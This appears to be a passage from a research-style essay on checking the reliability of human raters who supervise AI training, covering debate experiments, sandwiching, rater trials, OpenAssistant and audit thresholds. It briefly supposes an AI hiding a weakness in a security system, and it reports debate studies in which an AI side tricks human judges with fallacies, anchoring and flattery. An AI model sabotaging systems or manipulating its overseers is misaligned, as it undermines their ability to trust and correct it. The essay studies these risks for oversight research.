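| A planted flaw | A correct proof with one step altered | Real flaws may be harder to find |
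| A hidden source | Claims about a document that only the debaters can read | The judge never practises checking the source |
| Experts | A layperson judges a diagnosis that specialists have settled | Experts cost more and sometimes err |
| The crowd's average | How close a judge's probability is to everyone else's | Shared mistakes score well |

Waiting for events to settle raters' predictions is the method closest to forecasting. It suits predictions about whether code will pass a test that nobody has run yet, whether an experiment will replicate, or whether a proof will pass a computer check. But the median question in the Good Judgment data stayed open for 81 days, so many raters on six-week contracts would leave before their first question resolved.

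For some failures, later events would never provide a useful check on the judge. If an AI has hidden a weakness in a security system, three months without an incident don't show that the judge who approved the system was right.

With planted flaws, which are also used to test reviewers, the employer knows immediately whether a judge was right. But the person or model planting the flaws may have a recognisable style that judges learn to look for. To check for this, the employer can also test judges on an archive of real mistakes that reviewers missed at first and somebody found later. If judges find 80% of the planted flaws but only 40% of the archived ones, the planted flaws are too easy. The archive is also biased, because it contains only mistakes that somebody eventually caught.

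Researchers can test judges on realistic subjects by hiding the source material from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without seeing the scientific articles behind them, so they had to rely on what the AI systems told them, much as a manager relies on advisers.

In a method called sandwiching, non-experts try to get the right answer with an AI's help, and experts then mark the result. It is called that because the AI's ability lies between those of the two groups. In an influential 2022 test, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone, which seemed to show that laypeople could supervise it.

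Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and offered a less hopeful explanation. On factual questions, people who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Some may have succeeded by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. People who did this would earn excellent records without judging any arguments, and their advantage would disappear as models learned what they knew. Researchers can measure oversight more fairly by asking judges for an answer before they see the AI's work and leaving out the questions they get right at that stage.

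Whatever the source of the answers, judges should state a probability, not just pick a side. The Brier score then rewards judges for admitting they are unsure, which matters in oversight because uncertain verdicts can be sent to more people. It can also reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy. Recchia and colleagues showed half of their participants the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. Those participants were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, but their average Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329).

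The score in the last row of the table is the squared distance between a person's forecast and the crowd's average, so it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when researchers compared pairs of forecasters on 30 questions, the one closer to the crowd was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. In another study, scores of this type were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than good ones, so an employer might use them to decide whose work to check first. Using these scores means assuming that the crowd isn't biased, which is dangerous when a persuasive model could mislead everyone at once.

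### Judges who reward persuasion and flattery

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used AI-written debates about four detective stories to test whether rhetoric sways human judges. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side also tried to trick the judge by anchoring them on early information, using a logical fallacy, adding jargon or making its case longer. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

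Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved the judges' verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

Every participant in the study had a 100% approval rate on Prolific. Such a record doesn't make people immune to rhetoric, and the study can't show whether it helps at all, because no participants had lower rates for comparison.

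A record of accurate verdicts could also miss this weakness. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when nobody uses tricks, and a trick makes the judge 10 percentage points more likely to side with whoever uses it. The judge is right 80% of the time when the honest side uses the trick and 60% when the dishonest side does. If the employer's test contains equal numbers of both cases, the judge still averages 70%, the same as a 70%-accurate judge whom tricks never affect. In training, though, the debaters will use whatever tricks win, so the judge whom tricks never affect is far more valuable.

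The employer should therefore compare the two accuracies instead of averaging them. Detecting a 20-point gap in one judge, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 220 debates. At ten minutes each, that is nearly a working week, which is practical for a few senior reviewers but not for thousands of raters. The employer could test everyone else as a group, one level at a time. Giving five debates to each of fifty judges would show whether people at that level are easy to sway, but not which individuals are.

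Only 30% of participants correctly named the side that had used a trick. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have just rejected, so the difference does not establish that training people to recognise tricks would protect them.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a story, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. An employer can avoid this problem by having the truthful side speak first for half the judges and second for the other half.

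Across 242 written explanations, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Physical evidence may happen to have pointed to the culprit in these four stories, so this doesn't prove that it would help to give judges a checklist that asks them to name the evidence behind each claim before they vote. Such a checklist would be easy to test, though.

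Flattery is a more personal form of persuasion. An answer can flatter by praising the reader or agreeing with what the reader already thinks, and what pleases one rater may annoy another. Even raters told to mark flattery down, like those on Project Lily, may not notice it when the compliment seems deserved. Agreement scores would make the problem worse if most raters enjoy praise.

An employer can test whether a rater favors answers that contain compliments by adding the same compliment to one of two answers, chosen at random. A rater who picks the better answer much more often when it has the compliment than when the worse answer does is rewarding the compliment.

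Testing whether raters favor answers that agree with their own opinions requires a different method, because the employer has to know those opinions first. Carro and colleagues recorded what their judges believed before each debate. An employer could do the same, then count how often judges corrected a wrong initial answer and how often they abandoned a right one. A rater who never changes their mind will look accurate on every subject they already understand. More research won't necessarily help such a rater. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who searched online to check a chatbot's answers became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

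## Testing the system against other ways of getting feedback

Earned levels cost more to run than a single test, so an employer needs evidence that using them yields better raters. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned AI feedback raters to earned privileges or a simpler system. The nearest evidence comes from a volunteer project whose points and levels carried no privileges, and from studies of other ways to get feedback.

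### A fair trial

A company could run the missing trial by randomly assigning applicants to three groups. The first would work under earned levels, like the five-level design described earlier.

Raters in the second arm would take one test at entry and then all have the same standing. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes such a test. Seventy people applied, and the developers chose those whose ratings matched trusted evaluations, who justified their ratings clearly and who knew the subject.

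The third arm would admit everyone and use statistical weighting to reduce the influence of unreliable raters. It would test whether data from a varied crowd could match a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, as Anthropic's 2022 team hoped in a passage Coyne quotes.

Each arm gets the same total budget, which has to cover wages, tests, reviewers, appeals and software. Tests alone can use a lot of it. In a crowdsourcing job described in *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), 14 of the 50 items a worker could complete were test questions, and test answers made up almost a third of all answers collected.

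The arms will therefore produce different numbers of judgments. If errors are random, the value of n judgments with accuracy p grows roughly in proportion to

n × (2p − 1)²

The second factor rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.44 at 83%, so each judgment is worth about 21% more. Levels that improved accuracy this much would pay for themselves only if they raised the cost per judgment by less than 21%.

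| Measure | How to take it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hidden gold items, the same in every arm | Raters share the answers |
| Effect on training | Train a reward model on each arm's data and test it on expert-checked comparisons | The experts have tastes of their own |
| Loss of raters | Count who remains in each demographic group, starting from application | Some people never apply |
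| Resistance to collusion | A planted team tries to reverse chosen verdicts | One team may be unusually clumsy |
| Cost per usable judgment | Divide all spending by the judgments that enter training | Poor data can be cheap |

Experts' tastes could easily distort the reward-model test. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged every comparison. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the comparisons. A trial arm whose raters shared the experts' tastes would therefore look more accurate than it was. The trial should report comparisons with a checkable fault separately from those that depend on taste.

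To test resistance to collusion, the employer could hire 20 people to join each arm, earn whatever trust they can, and then vote together for the wrong answer on 100 marked comparisons. The employer would record how many of these votes the team wins, how long it takes someone to notice, and how many honest raters come under suspicion. The marked comparisons must not affect training or anyone's pay. One team per arm isn't enough, because even if a system catches three teams out of three, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 37%.

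### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose the trial has to distinguish 80% accuracy from 83%. A baseline of 80% is plausible, since Liu and colleagues cite reports of more than 20% noise in many preference datasets. The number of checked judgments needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / (0.83 − 0.80)²

or about 2,620. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

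This would be enough if every judgment came from a different person. Fifty judgments by one rater contain less information than one judgment each from fifty raters, because a careless person tends to be careless throughout. To correct for this, multiply n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of checked judgments per rater, and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same rater. If raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, ρ is 0.10² / (0.80 × 0.20), or about 0.06. With 50 checks per rater, the design effect is about 4.

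| Checked judgments per rater | Raters per arm | Checked judgments per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 287 | 5,740 |
| 50 | 213 | 10,650 |
| 100 | 189 | 18,900 |

Checking each rater more often soon stops helping. Even with unlimited gold items, the trial would need about 164 raters per arm, because a small arm may contain unusually good or bad raters by chance.

Raters may also differ more than this example assumes. *REALM* (2026) describes a dataset in which 4,048 crowdworkers marked personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions, and their agreement with the trusted labels ranged from 9% to 100%. If the standard deviation were 15 points instead of 10, with 50 checks per rater, the trial would need about 414 raters per arm.

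Raters who share a supervisor or a deadline may make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions can reduce the effective sample size. If raters work in teams of 20, and the teams' true averages have a standard deviation of two points, the number of raters required rises from 213 to about 340. This matters most in the earned-levels arm, where one lead's rubric can affect everyone, so that arm should have several leads who work independently.

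The 213 raters are those still working when the employer makes the final checks. If half of the applicants fail the entry tests and a quarter of the rest leave early, an arm needs about 570 applicants. That is still too few to compare losses between groups reliably. Detecting a difference between 40% of minority raters leaving and 30% of everyone else leaving takes about 350 people in each group. If 30% of applicants belong to the minority, an arm of 570 would include only about 170 of them. The employer could recruit extra minority applicants for this part of the trial.

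The trial should last at least 12 weeks, because under the five-level design nobody becomes a full rater in the first month. At $15 an hour and ten hours a week, wages for the 213 raters in each arm come to about $383,000, or $1.15 million for all three arms. Lambert estimates that a smaller six-week contract for preference data costs around $500,000, so a large AI company could afford the trial, but few universities could.

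### OpenAssistant

The closest precedent is OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers built the chatbot's training data. They wrote questions, played the part of the chatbot, labelled each other's messages and ranked competing replies. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings.

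OpenAssistant volunteers earned points for each task, with more points for harder tasks. Many of the points came later and depended on how other people labelled and ranked the contribution. Volunteers could lose points if others marked their replies as spam or voted them down. Point totals were used for leaderboards and raised a volunteer's level, but a higher level only showed that someone was a veteran. Kilcher and colleagues mention access to more engaging tasks as a possible future perk. OpenAssistant therefore tested a reputation score without privileges. It had no comparison group without points, so nobody can tell whether the points improved the data.

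The project normally collected three reviews of each reply. It merged people's rankings using a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. Moderators had a "Trollboard", a list of the users with the most negative labels, reports and downvotes. This helped a few moderators watch thousands of volunteers, although a careful person with unpopular opinions could end up near the top.

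Some evidence suggests that the moderation worked. An automatic detector scored deleted messages as more toxic than those that remained, with an average obscenity score of 1.97% compared with 0.57%. But we can infer little from this about whether volunteers ranked good answers correctly. The project also banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's replies, and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these checks couldn't catch everything.

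In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey reached people through the project's chat server, so it probably overrepresents the most active volunteers. A few power users supplied a large share of the data. If OpenAssistant had granted privileges based on points, these users would probably have gained most of the power.

The trained models' results don't clearly show how good the raters were. One Llama model trained with RLHF scored higher on two of four benchmarks than a version trained only on example conversations, and lower on the other two. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas a reward model needs training on the chatbot's own replies.

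### Experts, small teams, AI judges and users

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) partly blame limited quality controls for poor data in early projects such as OpenAssistant. For their own project at the chipmaker Nvidia, they hired specialists through the firms Scale AI and Translated. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. More than 6,400 people took part, and three to five of them judged each of about 40,000 comparisons.

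Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier scores. Both benchmarks test how well a model picks the better answer. However, the project had no comparison group of raters without credentials. Its raters' agreement was also very high partly because the project kept only the three closest judgments on each item and dropped items where even those were far apart.

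Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that specialists charge $150 an hour or more. At ten comparisons an hour, each judgment costs $15, which would buy ten judgments from raters who earn $15 an hour and work at the same pace. If ordinary raters are right 75% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote of nine is right 95% of the time. The vote becomes unreliable when most of the nine don't know enough to see the mistake.

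Ordinary raters can do well on familiar material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert judged 120 items from a German study of hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. An employer could therefore save money by sending experts only the items the crowd disagreed on. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) saw experts as the gold standard, but seven said limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

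**Small teams** suit tasks that take time to learn. For *OSReward* (2026), six computer science students judged recordings of AI agents operating computers. The students first tried the software, then three of them judged each recording and wrote down their reasons. Three experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI labels for Chinese chatbot answers. A reward model trained on about 38,000 comparisons labelled by people scored 0.647 on the paper's main test, while one trained on about 332,000 labelled by GPT-4o scored 0.549. People also wrote the answer key for that test, which may have favoured the model trained on human labels, but that model scored higher on an outside benchmark too.

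Wen and colleagues got their best score, 0.657, by combining the human data with the AI's labels. They used the human-trained reward model to filter those labels and corrected for a bias towards long answers.

**AI feedback with human checks** has also done well on a larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people label a small set of comparisons and showed similar examples to AI judges, which then helped sort millions more. One resulting reward model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. Both scores are higher than those of the models trained on specialists' judgments, but the two projects also differed in other ways.

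The human labels made a large difference. In an early round, filtering with them raised the average benchmark score 2.3 points above the starting model, while filtering by AI alone raised it by 0.1 points. Newer AI judges may do better than the ones in this test.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also had the same raters work in three ways. When raters saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol with search engines and AI assistants raised it to 3.2. Since the raters were the same, the difference must come from their working methods. An employer should probably try improving these methods before paying for a system of levels.

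Another hybrid, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), aims to match full human labelling by sending people only selected items.

AI judges need checking for their own biases. In Jha's tests, three open models agreed with crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with experts. They also reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the answers.

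**Ordinary users** know what they wanted from a chatbot, but they have no obligation to choose carefully. The company can't give them gold items or repeated questions, because they bring their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often attentive users prefer the stronger model, and η is again the share of choices that a person makes carefully. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error each way takes about 62 choices. ChatGPT shows users such pairs only occasionally, so many people would never reach 62. The method may also mistake someone who likes the weaker model's plainer style for a careless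 user.

The table compares these methods with earned levels. None of the studies planted colluders or tracked which groups of raters left, so the third and fourth columns are inferences.

| Method | Shown to do well at | Who may be missing | Exposure to collusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned levels | Nothing yet in AI feedback | People who disagree with reviewers | Colluders can earn power | Tests, audits and appeals |
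| Specialists from firms | Science, code, other languages | People without credentials | Depends on the firm's checks | $150 an hour or more for some |
| Small team | New or complicated tasks, answer keys | Most points of view | Easy to watch, but three friends can form a majority | Many hours per item |
| AI with human checks | Large numbers of ordinary comparisons | People whose views the AI doesn't reflect | No ring needed, since one AI repeats its own errors | Low per label, plus the human checks |
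| Ordinary users | Whether an answer suited the person who asked | People who never click | Anyone can open several accounts | Almost nothing per choice |

Companies still use human ratings where software can't verify the answer, as with the quality of a story. For mathematics and instructions with a fixed format, they can often create comparisons automatically. Lambert says that people now also focus on writing prompts and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models isn't public. But according to Bianet, in October 2026 firms were still recruiting specialists to train AI.

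### Warning signs in a running system

An auditor can check a running system without repeating the whole trial. The auditor might first ask for gold items (items with trusted answers), because only four of the practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* said they compared labels with such answers, while eight read a sample to see whether it passed the "sniff test". The thresholds below are suggestions that no study has validated.

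| Warning sign | Suggested threshold | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone qualifies | More than 90% of raters pass a promotion test | Whether good and bad raters still get different scores |
| Review scores outrun accuracy | Review scores rise 5 points in six months while accuracy on fresh gold items rises less than 1 | Lenient reviewers |
| Answers leak | Accuracy is 5 points higher on old gold items than on new ones of equal difficulty | How long each item has been in use |
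| Work gets worse after promotion | Accuracy falls 5 points within a month | AI use, sold accounts and rushed work |
| One group falls behind | Its promotion rate is below 80% of another group's, despite equal factual accuracy | Disputed items in the score |
| Removing raters changes the verdicts | More than 5% of majority verdicts reverse | Whose votes the filter removed |
| Too few people decide | One person supplies over 5% of judgments on a topic | Whether the topic has at least 20 raters |
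| Raters copy a chatbot | They repeat its known mistakes 20 points more often than supervised raters do | A supervised retest |
| Demotions are unreliable | More than 20% of appeals succeed | Automatic flags and unclear instructions |
| Firms train raters differently | Their shares of "much better" verdicts differ by 10 points on the same items | Each firm's instructions |

The filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tested reversed 18.6% of harm verdicts, far above the suggested 5%. With a rate that high, the company should have to explain why the remaining raters' view is better, though the rate wouldn't prove the filter wrong.

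Differences between firms can also be hard to interpret. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noticed that Scale AI's raters tended to give strong preferences, while Translated's more often called an answer only slightly better. They suspected that the firms had trained their raters differently, but the two groups had also judged different prompts. An auditor can check whether the prompts explain the difference by giving both firms the same items.

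Small samples will cause false alarms. With 1,000 independent gold answers before a promotion and 1,000 after it, chance alone seldom moves measured accuracy by more than 3.5 points, but with 100 of each, it can move it by 11. If the ten signs were independent and each had a 5% chance of appearing by luck in a given month, at least one would appear in about 40% of months. An auditor who sees one sign should collect a fresh sample before asking the company to change anything.
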